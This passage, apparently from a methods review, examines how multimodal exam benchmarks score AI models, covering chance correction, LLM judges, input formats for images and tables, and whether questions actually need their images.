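Subtracting a baseline c of 23.87% from scores on choice questions limits a perfect model to about 76%, against 100% on open questions, so the comparison favors the open questions. Dividing the result by 1 − c as well puts Gemini 1.5 Pro at 51.6% on choice questions, above its open-question score. With subtraction alone, six of the nine models that Ye and colleagues tested in mathematics scored lower on choice questions than on open ones. After the full correction, only one of the six, Llama-3.2-90B, still scores lower, with 2.0% against 3.9%.

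GPT-4o marked all of these answers, and Ye and colleagues checked 180 of its verdicts by hand. They agreed with 175 of them (97.22%). The researchers had been refining GPT-4o's prompt on the same sample, so the error rate on new answers may be higher. When GPT-4o was wrong, it tended to accept incomplete answers or treat two different formulas as equivalent.

### ImageCLEF 2026

ImageCLEF, a yearly evaluation campaign in which research teams compete on shared tasks, based the first edition of its exam task on *EXAMS-V*, with single-choice questions. ImageCLEF's *MultimodalReasoning* (2026) adds a second track, in which teams receive an image of a question without options and have to produce a free-form answer. Predictions must be in JSON, with one field for the question's identifier and one for the answer. Teams may use only models whose weights are public, so the results don't cover the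 strongest commercial systems.

Basem and Christlein (2026), in *FAU at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning*, describe an entry that came third in the choice track and first in the open track. For the choice track, they mostly read the answer from the model's scores instead of having it write one. A language model scores every possible next piece of text, so they ended the prompt with "ANSWER:" and chose the letter from A to E with the highest score. This method always gives a readable answer, and the scores of several models can be added together.

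Basem and Christlein's entry scored 71.08% on 1,117 questions in six languages, and the winning team scored 84.06%. They conclude that controlling the output matters as much as choosing the model, but their evidence is stronger for the importance of model choice. Single models ranged from about 51% to 68%, while their tables don't compare the same model with and without the letter scoring. Two extra steps lowered accuracy. Adding a machine transcript of the text in the image cut one model from 68.22% to 55.42%, and further training on exam questions cut another from 68.49% to 58.01%.

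The same set of answers scored 69.56% when the program required an exact match with the key and 71.08% under the official rule, a difference of 17 questions. The official rule allowed for questions with more than one accepted answer.

The organisers ranked open-track entries by COMET, a trained metric developed for judging translations that compares the meaning of two texts. They also reported BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, which mainly reward shared words and phrases. Basem and Christlein won with a COMET score of 0.6488. They removed reasoning traces, prefixes such as "Answer:" and repeated fragments from the models' replies, because extra text lowers scores on all four metrics.

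The COMET score of 0.6488 does not mean that 65% of the answers were right. In development tests, a version of Mistral Small scored 0.4248 on COMET even though its answers shared almost no wording with the reference answers (a BLEU score of 0.0040). The ranking also depends on the metric. The team in fourth place by COMET had the highest BLEU and ROUGE-L scores of the top four, so ranking those four by shared wording would have put it first.

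### Japan's National Assessment, marked three ways

In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions*, Takami, Tateisi and colleagues (2026) marked the same written answers in three ways, which allows the markers to be compared. They used all the Grade 9 questions from the 2022 National Assessment of Academic Ability, which Japan's education ministry gives to every pupil in Grades 6 and 9. That year, 928,509 students sat the Grade 9 questions.

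There are 44 items: 21 in science, 14 in mathematics and 9 in Japanese. Twenty are multiple choice and 24 need a written answer. The researchers typed out the text and attached the figures as separate images. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which newer models have since overtaken. Each model had to reply with a single label or a one-line answer and no explanation. GPT-5 sometimes returned nothing or wrote too much in trial runs, so the researchers added a line to its prompt, and no other model's, requiring the format.

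The first marker was a formula called character-level F1. It counts the characters that the model's answer shares with the official answer, doubles that number and divides by the total length of the two answers. On the mirror question, the wrong answer "35°" shares two of its three characters with the official "25°" and scores 4/6, or 0.67. The right answer "25 degrees" has nine characters without the space, shares two with the official answer, and scores 4/12, or 0.33.

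The second marker was GPT-4o, used as an LLM judge. The third was a pair of researchers, one with professional experience as a schoolteacher, who marked the answers independently. They used the official answer, the conditions for a correct answer and examples of students' answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that the LLM judge and the researchers marked correct for four of the models, on the ten written items in science and the ten in mathematics.

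| | Science: F1 | Science: judge | Science: people | Maths: F1 | Maths: judge | Maths: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.489 | 50 | 75 | 0.623 | 60 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.324 | 60 | 70 | 0.358 | 80 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.661 | 80 | 90 | 0.542 | 60 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.521 | 30 | 45 | 0.695 | 80 | 90 |

Character overlap (F1) is a poor way to mark answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest F1 in science of all 11 models, but human markers ranked it joint third. Gemma 3, a small open model, had nearly the same F1 (0.329), and human markers gave it only 30%.

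The judge did better in science, where its marks had a correlation of 0.90 with the human marks across the 11 models, though it was 10 points stricter on average. Students averaged 57.7% on the ten written science items, and GPT-5 and two Claude models scored above that when people marked their answers but below it when the judge did. In mathematics the correlation was 0.60, and the judge was not consistently strict. It gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 80%, while people gave it 55%. GPT-4o marked its own answers more harshly than people did in all three subjects, despite the known worry that LLM judges favour their own output.

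In Japanese the correlation was close to zero, mostly because the test has only four written items, each worth 25 points. The human markers gave eight of the 11 models exactly 25%, so there was almost no variation in their scores to compare with the judge's. The models did badly compared with students, who got 71.2% on the same items. All of the models failed to write kanji from dictation, and some invented a plausible sentence when the question told them to quote one from the image.

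The human marks are also imperfect. The two markers agreed on only 7 of GPT-5's 10 written mathematics answers, and their Cohen's kappa was 0. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the expected agreement, which is the same form as the correction for guessing. Together with the average mark of 85%, this means that one marker passed all ten answers and the other passed seven. Takami and colleagues treat their human marking as a preliminary check.

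The small number of questions affects the multiple-choice results too. Three models, including the older GPT-4o, got all four mathematics items right, and GPT-5 got three. For a score of four out of four, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the uncertainty in a percentage, runs from 51% to 100%. A model that gets 51% of such questions right in the long run would still get all four right about one time in 15. On the 11 science items, GPT-5 got ten right and GPT-4o got five, which is much better evidence of a difference between the models.

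Takami and colleagues also ran nine of the models, leaving out the two open ones, with the images removed. Multiple-choice accuracy fell from 72.8% to 66.7%, and F1 on the written answers fell from 0.479 to 0.429. Nearly all of the loss was in science, where multiple-choice accuracy fell from 64.6% to 53.5%, a net loss of 11 correct answers out of 99. In mathematics it fell from 83.3% to 77.8%, and in Japanese it rose from 82.2% to 86.7%. Each of these two changes means little because it is a net difference of only two answers, out of 36 in mathematics and 45 in Japanese.

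The prompts also left out the full text of the options by default. In the test without images, a model may therefore have lost some options along with the figure, which could partly explain the fall in science scores.

### Worked solutions, essays and partial credit

Exam boards often give marks for the steps of a solution. Suppose an exam offers three marks for finding the angle between the two rays in the mirror question, with working shown. The candidate gets one mark for stating that the angles of incidence and reflection are equal, one for finding 25° and one for adding the two angles to get 50°. A candidate who writes 25° + 25° = 40° would get two marks. Ye and colleagues mark only the final answer, so a model that made the same mistake would get none, while a model that reached 50° by faulty reasoning would get full marks.

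Partial credit distinguishes near misses from hopeless answers, and correct answers reached by luck from those reached by sound reasoning. It also provides more information per question, which is valuable when there are only ten. It is hard to predict whether partial credit would raise or lower the models' overall scores, because it gives marks to near misses but takes them away from lucky answers.

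Some exams mark answers as right or wrong but also record the type of answer each student gave. One of the Japanese mathematics items asks students to prove that the sum of two even numbers that differ by 4 is a multiple of 4. The expected proof writes the sum as 4(n + 1) and states that n + 1 is an integer. The marking scheme also accepts 4n + 4 if the student states that both terms are multiples of 4. The official report sorts the students' answers by type, with 20.0% giving the expected proof, 2.0% giving the 4n + 4 version and 19.6% writing nothing. Benchmark builders could use such a table to check whether a model makes the same mistakes as students, which Takami and colleagues propose as a next step.

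Marking the steps of a solution would require a judge that can follow them. The 97.22% agreement on *MMSciBench* was for comparing final answers, which is easier. The errors that Ye and colleagues found, passing incomplete answers and confusing different formulas, would matter more if each step were marked.

Zhu and colleagues scored the longer written answers in MULTI with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, and measures how much of the two texts that sequence covers. A good answer can score low because it uses different words from the reference, so human experts, who were allowed to use textbooks, got only 46.4%. No model got half of that. Zhu and colleagues did not score questions that ask for a drawing.

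None of these benchmarks includes essays. A model can't guess an essay, but word overlap and answer keys don't measure an essay's quality. Marking essays therefore requires either trained human markers, like the teachers who marked models' answers to the 2026 gaokao, or an LLM judge with a detailed marking scheme.

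## How images, tables and page layouts reach the model

One science question in Japan's 2022 National Assessment is about air pressure at a place marked P. An instrument there reads 916 hectopascals (hPa), but the weather map shows 1016 hPa. Students discuss this in speech balloons around the pictures. One explains that the lines on the map show readings converted to their value at sea level, and another concludes that the reading at P is lower because P is high up. The test-taker then chooses one of three options to complete a sentence about the column of air above P. Based on the physics, the answer should be "gets shorter".

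Takami and colleagues use this page to show why exam papers suit people better than machines. The panels have irregular borders, and nothing on the page marks the reading order. A reader has to connect 916 with the instrument, 1016 with the map, and each balloon with the pictures it is about. The layout helps people because it repeats information. One balloon states both pressures in words, so a student who reads it can follow the discussion without reading the map or the instrument.

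A benchmark builder can pass this page to a model in four ways, each of which tests a different mix of skills.

| Input form | What the model receives | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Typed text, with the figures as image files | Read the figures and match each one to the text |
| Interleaved | Typed text, with each figure at its place in the text | Read the figures |
| Snapshot | One image of the whole question | Read the print, work out the layout and read the figures |
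| Conversion to text | Recognised text and written descriptions of the figures | Reason from text that may have lost something |

Takami and colleagues gave the models text and figures separately and typed the text in reading order, so the models didn't have to work out which balloon comes first. If the typed text includes the balloon with both numbers, the models don't have to read the map either, and the question becomes mainly a test of physics. The paper's abstract describes the dataset as preserving real exam layouts, which is true of the individual figures, but the models were not shown whole pages.

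Interleaved input helps most when a question has several similar pictures, because the model can use their positions to tell which one a sentence refers to. Some papers use "interleaved" differently. Das and colleagues call *EXAMS-V* interleaved because its figures and text share a single picture, a format this report calls snapshot input.

When a model is given a question as a snapshot, a wrong answer could come from a misread digit, a balloon read out of order or a physics mistake, and the score does not show which. MMMU-Pro also has a snapshot version, called vision-only, and MathReal uses photographs of homework, which add camera flaws.

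Converting exam questions to text lets a language model that cannot process images take the test. One program recognises the printed characters, and a vision-language model writes a caption for the picture. The language model can't recover anything that these two tools miss.

A written description may also be less helpful than the picture it replaces. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) took 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national exam for school leavers, and replaced the diagrams, graphs and tables in 393 of them with written descriptions. Language models then used this text to estimate how hard each question was for students, who had the original visuals. In mathematics, questions with visuals were about 0.39 standard deviations easier for students than those without, but the models' estimates showed almost no difference (0.01).

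### EXAMS-V

In *EXAMS-V*, 5,086 of the 20,932 questions (24%) include a figure, table, graph or scientific symbol, and the rest are pictures of plain text. Chinese questions, which come from the gaokao, account for 1,991 of the 5,086. Excluding all Chinese questions lowers the share of visual questions to 17%. A score therefore depends mostly on reading print in many languages and knowing the subject, and much less on interpreting diagrams.

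The annotators who cropped the questions also tagged each one with the kinds of visual content it contained. The crops preserve small features of the exam papers that can lead a model to answer wrongly. In one Arabic example, the options have no letters beside them, but the prompt asks for A, B, C or D, so the model has to count down the list. Das and colleagues attribute the low Arabic scores to the missing letters. GPT-4V scored 24.29% on the Arabic questions, against a chance baseline of 19.83%.

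Das and colleagues ran their experiments in December 2023, so the results are dated. Given the snapshots, GPT-4V scored 42.78% and Google's Gemini Pro Vision scored 31.13%. The researchers also converted the questions to text, using the program Tesseract to recognise characters and GPT-4V to write captions. Given this text, GPT-4 scored 47.11%, Gemini Pro 43.99% and GPT-3.5 39.47%. Das and colleagues conclude that it helps to separate extracting the visual information from reasoning about it.

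GPT-4 with converted text led GPT-4V by 4 points overall, but the lead comes largely from one national exam, which Croatia offers in Croatian, Serbian and Italian. GPT-4 led by 34 points in Serbian, 14 in Italian and 11 in Croatian, while GPT-4V led by 27 points in German and 24 in French. If each of the 11 languages counts equally, GPT-4V averages 41.4% and GPT-4 41.2%, so the 4-point lead overstates the advantage of converted text.

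GPT-4 had help from GPT-4V, whose captions often transcribed and translated the question. Some captions also gave GPT-4V's opinion on the answer. One described a truth table, a grid listing the output of a logical expression for every input, and then recommended option D.

The paper's examples also show what gets lost in conversion. In the truth-table question, a bar over a letter means "not". Tesseract skipped the whole table and turned some of the barred letters into Š and Č, which are ordinary letters in Croatian. Another question asks for the concentration of a saturated copper sulphate solution at 70 °C, given its density, 1.370 g/cm³, and a graph of how much of the salt dissolves in 100 g of water at each temperature. If the curve reads 50 g at 70 °C, every 150 g of solution contains 50 g of salt, so a litre, which weighs 1,370 g, contains 456.7 g (option C). The caption describes a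 curve that rises with temperature but doesn't give its height at 70 °C, so a model that works from the text has to recall that figure or guess.

Das and colleagues also compared the two vision-language models on small sets of Croatian questions, sorted by visual content.

| Visual content | Questions | GPT-4V (%) | Gemini Pro Vision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 50 | 62.0 | 48.0 |
| Figure | 50 | 60.0 | 22.0 |
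| Scientific symbol | 36 | 52.8 | 25.0 |
| Graph | 50 | 42.0 | 26.0 |
| Table | 40 | 27.5 | 37.5 |

GPT-4V answered 11 of the 40 table questions correctly (95% interval about 16% to 43%), which is close to guessing, and 30 of the 50 figure questions (46% to 72%). Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but the table questions may have been harder, and the results table gives no student scores that could show their difficulty. The other comparisons are weaker. Gemini Pro Vision's apparent advantage on tables is only four questions, and the difference between GPT-4V's scores on graphs and tables could be due to chance.

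### The same exam in Croatian and Serbian

Croatia's exam allows a much better comparison, because students can sit the same questions in different languages. Croatian and Serbian speakers can usually understand each other, but the Croatian paper uses the Latin alphabet and the Serbian paper uses Cyrillic. Das and colleagues give these average scores on the matched questions, in per cent:

| | Croatian | Serbian | Italian |
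|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, snapshot | 62.56 | 40.44 | 62.11 |
| Gemini Pro Vision, snapshot | 33.33 | 28.76 | 45.25 |
| GPT-4, text and captions | 80.53 | 75.29 | 76.60 |

GPT-4V's scores differ by 22.12 points between Croatian and Serbian, though the paper's text gives 20.12, probably because of a subtraction error. The gap is only about 5 points for GPT-4, which received text that Tesseract had already converted from print. This suggests that GPT-4V had more trouble reading Cyrillic from images than understanding Serbian. Gemini Pro Vision's small gap is less informative because its score was not far above chance in either language, which left little room for it to do worse in one of them.

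A year and a half later, the ImageCLEF campaign used *EXAMS-V* as the training and validation data for a competition and added a new test set. *Overview of ImageCLEF 2025* (Dimitrov, Hee and colleagues, 2025) describes the 3,565 new questions, which cover 13 languages, including Kazakh, Urdu and Spanish for the first time. Most came from recent school exams, but the Kazakh questions came from scanned textbooks. About 37% of the questions have visual content, up from 24% in *EXAMS-V*. The builders left out questions that ran over a page break, which removes one of the harder layout problems in real exam papers.

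Eleven teams submitted results. The winner scored 81.40% across all languages, the runner-up 59.94%, and the organisers' baseline, a small model, 27.01%. The winning team used three Google models in sequence. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a description of each question, Gemini 1.5 Pro checked it against the image and put any stray text into the right language, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the question. Most of the other teams used Qwen models from Alibaba. The 2026 winner scored 84.06%, but on different questions in fewer languages, so the two winning scores aren't directly comparable.

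The test set included 203 questions that appear in Croatian, Serbian and Italian versions. Dimitrov and colleagues write that the competing models did about 20 points worse in Serbian and suggest that Cyrillic is to blame. In their results, only the winning team had a gap that large. It scored 95.07% in Croatian and 71.43% in Serbian, a difference of 48 questions. The other three teams that entered both languages had gaps of 1.5 to 3 points, or three to six questions. They scored between 53% and 62%, well above chance, so a large gap would have been visible. The winner's lower Serbian score may therefore come from its own chain of models. One possible cause is the step that rewrote text into the declared language, since Serbian is easy to mistake for Croatian, but this can't be confirmed from the published scores.

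Dimitrov and colleagues tested whether recognised text helps a model that also has the image. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the snapshot with and without text from a character-recognition service, and report that the text brought a slight gain in English and a slight loss in Bulgarian. Basem and Christlein's 2026 entry did much worse with added text, losing almost 13 points with one model. Converting questions to text helped in 2023, when models read images poorly. With stronger models, extra text adds less, and its errors can mislead.

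### Typed text against pictures of text

*EXAMS-V* doesn't show how much accuracy a model loses when it reads questions as images, because GPT-4V never received the same questions as typed text. *VisTIRA* (2026) measured this loss by converting 5,000 text-only mathematics problems into images. GPT-5 solved 79.94% of them as text and 73.94% as images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, lost 5.4 percentage points. The newer Qwen3-VL models lost only 1 to 2 points on a sample of 814 problems, where the smaller loss is about nine questions. The paper attributes the improvement to better image encoders and training.

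The gap persists in current models. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) rendered 500 mathematics problems in black type on a white background, and every model did worse on the images than on the text. Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B also showed a clear gap, especially on harder material such as the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond.

Misread characters don't seem to be the main reason models lose accuracy when a question is shown as an image. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) compared seven models on seven benchmarks and concluded that the major cause is that models tend to reason less when the question arrives as an image. The results of *VISTA-Bench* (2026) are consistent with this. Most of the models it tested lost accuracy when text was shown as an image, and several strong ones lost more on reasoning and knowledge questions than on perception questions. If misreading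 were the whole problem, one would expect accuracy on perception questions to fall at least as much.

A model may have learned the physics needed for the weather-map question and still fail the snapshot version because it answers too quickly. Prompting it to reason step by step could then raise its score without improving its vision.

The size of the loss on real exam papers is less certain, because a clean white image with a few lines of text is unusual input for a model trained on web pages and scanned documents. *Reading, Not Thinking* also tested pages from research papers and Wikipedia, where the gap between image and text was much smaller and images sometimes gave better results. A crop from an exam paper looks more like those pages than like rendered text, so snapshot input may lower scores by less than 6 points on an ordinary page, though the loss could be larger on a page with balloons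 and vertical writing.

### EuraGovExam

*EuraGovExam* is a harder test of snapshot input, with over 8,000 civil service questions in five script families. The researchers cropped every question by hand and did not let models use tools for character recognition, translation, search or calculation. The only text in the prompt is an instruction to end with "The answer is X", where X is a letter. Images keep their original resolution unless they exceed a model's limit, in which case the evaluation script shrinks them.

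Of the 28 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 86.99%, followed by GPT-5 at 85.80% and OpenAI's o3 at 84.26%. All three date from 2025, and newer models have overtaken them. The best open model, Qwen2-VL-72B, scored 44.65%. That 42-point gap partly reflects the choice of open models, which were mostly small or from 2024. Several models scored below the 23.7% expected from random guessing, including LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B at 7.21%. The paper attributes these scores to guessing, but it is more likely that the models often failed to return an answer in the required form, which the script counts as wrong.

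The paper's main claim is that the region a question comes from affects models' accuracy more than its subject does. The researchers calculated the variance in each model's accuracy across the five regions and across the 17 subjects, then averaged each variance over the 28 models. The regional variance was 160.53 and the subject variance 64.20, a ratio of 2.50 (the introduction gives 2.52). The corresponding standard deviations, which measure the typical distance from a model's own average, are 12.7 points for regions and 8.0 points for subjects. The researchers attribute the difference to script and page layout, citing vertical Japanese text and the small pronunciation guides printed beside Japanese characters.

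Regional differences are hard to separate from differences in difficulty, though. Five governments set these exams for different jobs and with different mixes of subjects, and the EU questions are official samples instead of past exam questions. The researchers acknowledge this and mention a two-way analysis of variance that partly accounts for it, but they don't report the results.

The problem is clearest for India. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 69.23% on the Indian questions and between 87.59% and 95.51% in the other four regions. India accounts for nearly all of the regional variance in its scores, which falls from about 81 to about 10 without the Indian questions. The remaining variance is a third of the model's variance across subjects (about 30, with the Indian questions included). The Indian questions may be harder to read, or they may just be harder to answer. In its error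 analysis, the paper attributes the failures on the Indian questions partly to gaps in reasoning and knowledge.

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 87.59% of the Japanese questions correctly, so the images are legible and the questions answerable. Gemini 3 Pro, a later model from the same company, answered only about 30% of the same questions correctly, though it scored over 96% on Taiwan's. Difficulty can't explain the Japanese results, so the researchers take the drop as a sign that Japanese documents remain a problem for newer models.

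Part of the regional effect could come from the answer format. The script accepts only letters from A to E, while Japanese and Korean civil service papers usually number their options. A model that replies with the number printed on the page would score nothing, even if it read the question correctly. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, low-cost model, fit this pattern. It scored 73.29% on Taiwan's questions and 54.37% on the EU's, but only 13.99% on South Korea's and 7.13% on Japan's, far below what guessing would earn. Long reasoning that hits the limit on output length would also count as a wrong answer. The results tables don't separate missing answers from wrong ones, so they don't show how much of the regional effect comes from the answer format.

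The researchers examined ten failures in detail, two from each region, and judged that six resulted from script or layout. They write that this 6:4 split closely mirrors the 2.52 ratio, but 6 to 4 is a ratio of 1.5, and ten hand-picked cases could hardly confirm such a figure anyway.

All 28 models got the same 50 questions wrong, 0.6% of the total. Thirty of these are from India and none are from Taiwan. Many combine non-Latin script with formulas, nested tables or circuit diagrams. If 28 models guessed independently on a five-option question, at least one would be right more than 99% of the time, so something must have led them away from the listed answer. Some of the 28 often gave no valid answer, which weakens this argument a little. The cause could be a good trap, a detail too small to read or an error in the answer key. Checking the 50 keys by hand would not take long.

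A cleaner test would give the models the same questions as typed text, in the original language and in English translation. If Japanese scores rose with typed text, the problem would be reading. If Indian scores stayed low in every version, the questions themselves would be hard. The researchers propose similar experiments as future work.

### Tables as pictures and as text

Tables are a special case because they can be given to a model as text without losing any content. Formats such as HTML mark each row, column and merged cell, which preserves the structure that plain character recognition tends to destroy. However, a model given a table as text doesn't have to follow a column down the page, which may be part of what the exam question was meant to test.

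Studies disagree on whether models do better with tables as pictures or as text. *Table Understanding and (Multimodal) LLMs* (2025) found that pictures beat text by about 1 to 13% on average, but the lead came from two of its datasets, and text did as well or better on the others. *RealHiTBench* (2025) found that pictures did worse than text, although adding a picture to the text helped with complex tables. Its tables come from spreadsheets, including government statistics, and some are so large that the picture blurs or cuts off part of the data. This should matter less for exam tables, since most fit on part of a page.

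Newer benchmarks control the comparison more tightly. *TABVERSE* (2026) writes each table in HTML, Markdown and LaTeX, renders a picture from each version, and asks the same question every time. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) leaves the rest of a document as text and switches only the tables between HTML and pictures made from that HTML. *TableVista* (2026) also varies how the question is presented, either as typed text beside a picture of the table (separate input) or inside the picture (a snapshot).

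Models find data harder still to use when it is drawn as a chart. In *Format Matters* (2025), 12 models judged evidence that came as a table, as a chart of the same data, or as both. Eleven did better with the table than with the chart. All 12 did better with both than with the chart alone, but six did best with the table alone, which suggests that the chart sometimes interfered with their use of the numbers in the table.

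Some tables contain pictures, such as flags, club badges and small charts. *MMTABREAL* (Trivedi, Titiya and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 such tables from open sources and 4,021 questions about them. The researchers tested the same tables in five input forms, which exam benchmarks rarely do, though these questions don't come from exams. The figures below are percentages of exactly correct answers on "implicit" questions, where a picture supplies a step in the reasoning but appears in neither the question nor the answer.

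| Input | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, pictures removed | 24.1 | 14.1 |
| Text, with machine captions for the pictures | not tested | 19.7 |
| Text, with the pictures in place | 36.4 | 24.6 |
| Whole table as one image | 38.9 | 33.8 |
| Text, with the pictures replaced by checked descriptions | 50.6 | 39.7 |

People got 75.8% on a smaller set of tables. Both models are old, but the pattern is informative. Replacing the pictures with accurate descriptions raised GPT-4o mini's score from about 36% to 51%, so it was missing many questions because it couldn't identify what the pictures showed. Other failings account for the remaining 25-point gap to the human score. Trivedi and colleagues attribute the weak results with machine captions to the captioning model not having the question, so its captions could leave out the detail that mattered. The comparison is flawed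 because the prompts for the top and bottom rows included a worked example and the others did not.

The *EXAMS-V* caption of the copper sulphate graph failed in the same way. Someone who knew the question was about 70 °C would have read off the value at that temperature.

### Questions with several images

Snapshot input needs no extra work for questions with several pictures, since the pictures keep their places and labels on the page. With separate input, the builder has to work out which picture belongs to which question. For *KorMedMCQA-V*, Choi, Bae and colleagues (2026) extracted images from the official PDFs of the Korean Medical Licensing Examination for 2012 to 2023, matched the picture number printed near each image to the number in the question, and checked every match by hand. The dataset has 1,534 typed questions with 2,043 images, such as X-rays, CT scans and heart traces. About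 30% of the questions have more than one image, and nearly all of those have exactly two.

The models received the images in their original order. The table shows accuracy by number of images, in per cent.

| | One image (1,069 questions) | Two (426) | Three or more (39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 51 models | 57.0 | 53.8 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.7 | 96.0 | 87.2 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 97.6 | 95.5 | 92.3 |
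| GPT-5 | 94.7 | 92.0 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 85.2 | 80.5 | 76.9 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that all models get worse with more images, but Gemma 3 27B scored 57.1% with one image and 57.7% with two, and MedGemma 27B, a medical model, rose from 56.3% to 59.2%. The last column covers only 39 questions, too few for fine distinctions. Gemini 3.0 Pro, which dropped to 87.2%, missed five of them, and Gemini 3.0 Flash missed three. Most models' scores fall slightly from one image to two, but that comparison uses far more questions. The fall may come from the difficulty of combining two images, or examiners may add a second image when a case is complicated.

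Choi and colleagues also combined the image questions with the text-only questions from the 2022 and 2023 exams, as a candidate would see them. On average, the 51 models scored higher on text questions than on image questions, by 4.0 points in 2022 and 1.8 in 2023. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 99.3% on the 2023 text questions and 94.3% on those with images. Under the official pass marks of 60% overall and 40% in each session, 15 of the 51 models passed in 2022 and 20 in 2023. Several models met the overall mark but failed because they scored below 40% in one 20-question session.

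## Whether a question needs its image

On the Korean medical exam, Gemini 3.0 Pro answered 97.7% of the questions with one image correctly. That score doesn't show how often it needed the image, such as an X-ray or ECG, to answer.

*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng et al., 2024) describes two questions from MMMU, the college-level benchmark, that a text-only model answered correctly. One shows a political cartoon and asks which group gave the strongest support to the Grange, "represented by the standing figure". The options are Western farmers, urban immigrants, wealthy industrialists and middle-class managers. The Grange was a farmers' organization founded in the late 19th century. The question names it, so anyone who knows what it was can answer without seeing the cartoon.

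The second question asks the student to label five stages of infection by a bacteriophage (a virus that attacks bacteria) on a figure lettered A to E. The four options list the stages in different orders, and only one matches how an infection proceeds: attachment, penetration, biosynthesis, maturation, lysis. All four also put lysis, the bursting of the cell, at E, which strongly suggests that the letters follow the order of events. A careful person would still check the figure, because the letters could be anywhere on it. The model, Llama-3-70B, replied that it could not see the image but that the standard sequence made the first option likely.

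Other questions cannot be answered without the image, though this can depend on the answer options. The mirror question from the first section gives the angle only in the diagram, so as a fill-in-the-blank question it needs the image. With the options 25°, 50°, 65° and 90°, a guesser who knows how examiners invent wrong answers would choose 25° without seeing the diagram, because 65° is 90° minus 25° and 50° is twice 25°.

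### Ways to check

The simplest check is to run the questions again without their images. If the images are essential, this text-only baseline should be close to the chance baseline. The check requires typed questions, because with snapshot input, deleting the image deletes the question too. Running it on *EXAMS-V* or *EuraGovExam* would therefore mean typing out every question first. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) splits the input further, giving models the options alone, the options with the question, the options with the image, and the complete item. A score above chance on the options alone means that the options contain clues.

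The wording of the prompt affects how well a model does without the image. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that GPT-5.1 usually did better when asked the question as if the image were attached than when told that the image was missing and asked to guess. A baseline in which the model is told the image is missing may therefore be too low. They also trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the held-out questions, it beat every leading vision-language model they tested, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A model not trained on the public questions would have missed many of the patterns this one used.

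A second check replaces the image with a written caption. Das and colleagues did this for *EXAMS-V* by giving GPT-4 captions. If a text-only model then succeeds, answering the question requires the information in the picture, but not necessarily the ability to see it.

Researchers can also swap in a different picture. If the mirror question comes with a diagram of a 40° ray, a model that reads the diagram should answer 40°, and one that still answers 25° is relying on memory or the answer options. If researchers instead redraw the original 25° figure by hand, the answer should stay 25°. They can also add a perception question, such as "Which angle does the diagram mark?", and check whether models that get the main question right also get this one right.

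### MathVista and ScienceQA without their images

MathVista (Lu et al., 2023) included a text-only baseline. The models are long out of date, but the results are still informative about the questions. All figures are percentages.

| | All questions | Geometry problems | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, question only | 29.2 | 44.7 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4V, with the image | 49.9 | 50.5 | 57.5 |
| People | 60.3 | 48.4 | 73.0 |

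Random guessing scores 17.9% overall, and guessing the most frequent answers scores 26.3%, only 3 points below GPT-4 without images. Lu and colleagues conclude that the benchmark requires reasoning about pictures, which is fair for the benchmark as a whole. One word problem, for example, asks for the mode of the number of laps a racing driver completed each day, and the lap counts appear only in the table in the picture.

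On geometry problems, by contrast, the image added less than 6 points, probably because many of these problems state their lengths and angles in words. Adding machine-generated captions and text recognized in the images lowered GPT-4's geometry score from 44.7% to 31.7% but raised its score on word problems from 8.6% to 31.2%. A caption helps when it lists the numbers in a table, but it can mislead the model when it describes a triangle vaguely or wrongly.

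For ScienceQA, Lu and colleagues trained Top-Down, a small model from 2018, several times with different parts of the input hidden. It scored 59.02% on the test set with the full input and 56.61% without the images. Only about half of the questions have an image, but the gain was no larger on those questions alone, where the score rose from 52.80% to 54.88% with the images.

Even that small gain is doubtful evidence that the images help. The test set has 4,241 questions, so a gain of 2.4 points is about 102 more correct answers. If the test set has the same share of image questions as the whole benchmark, a gain of 2.1 points on those is about 43 answers, and the other 59 or so come from questions with no image. The two scores come from separately trained models, and the difference in training evidently mattered at least as much as the images.

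On ScienceQA, a model scored 54.44% when it received the question and the options without the image or passage, almost 15 points above chance. Lu and colleagues call the dataset "robust and reliable in distribution" because the model scored no better than chance when it received only the question (39.85%) or only the image (39.87%). Those two scores show that shuffling the options worked, but they don't support the broader conclusion. In both runs the model had to choose between shuffled options that it could not see, so it could hardly have beaten chance on any set of questions.

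The small gain doesn't prove that the images are useless either, since a weak model can fail to use a picture that matters. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *MMEvalPro*, where they measured how many questions in three benchmarks need no image. For example, one ScienceQA question about a falcon can be answered from the common knowledge that falcons catch prey with their feet. They also tested GPT-4o with and without images on multiple-choice questions from each benchmark. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures.

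| | MMMU | ScienceQA (image questions) | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need no image | 2.97% | 43.08% | 5.37% |
| Random guessing | 26.04% | 35.53% | 32.41% |
| GPT-4o without the image | 46.09% | 67.62% | 45.19% |
| GPT-4o with the image | 54.85% | 84.13% | 55.16% |
| Share of the above-chance score that remains without the image | 70% | 66% | 56% |

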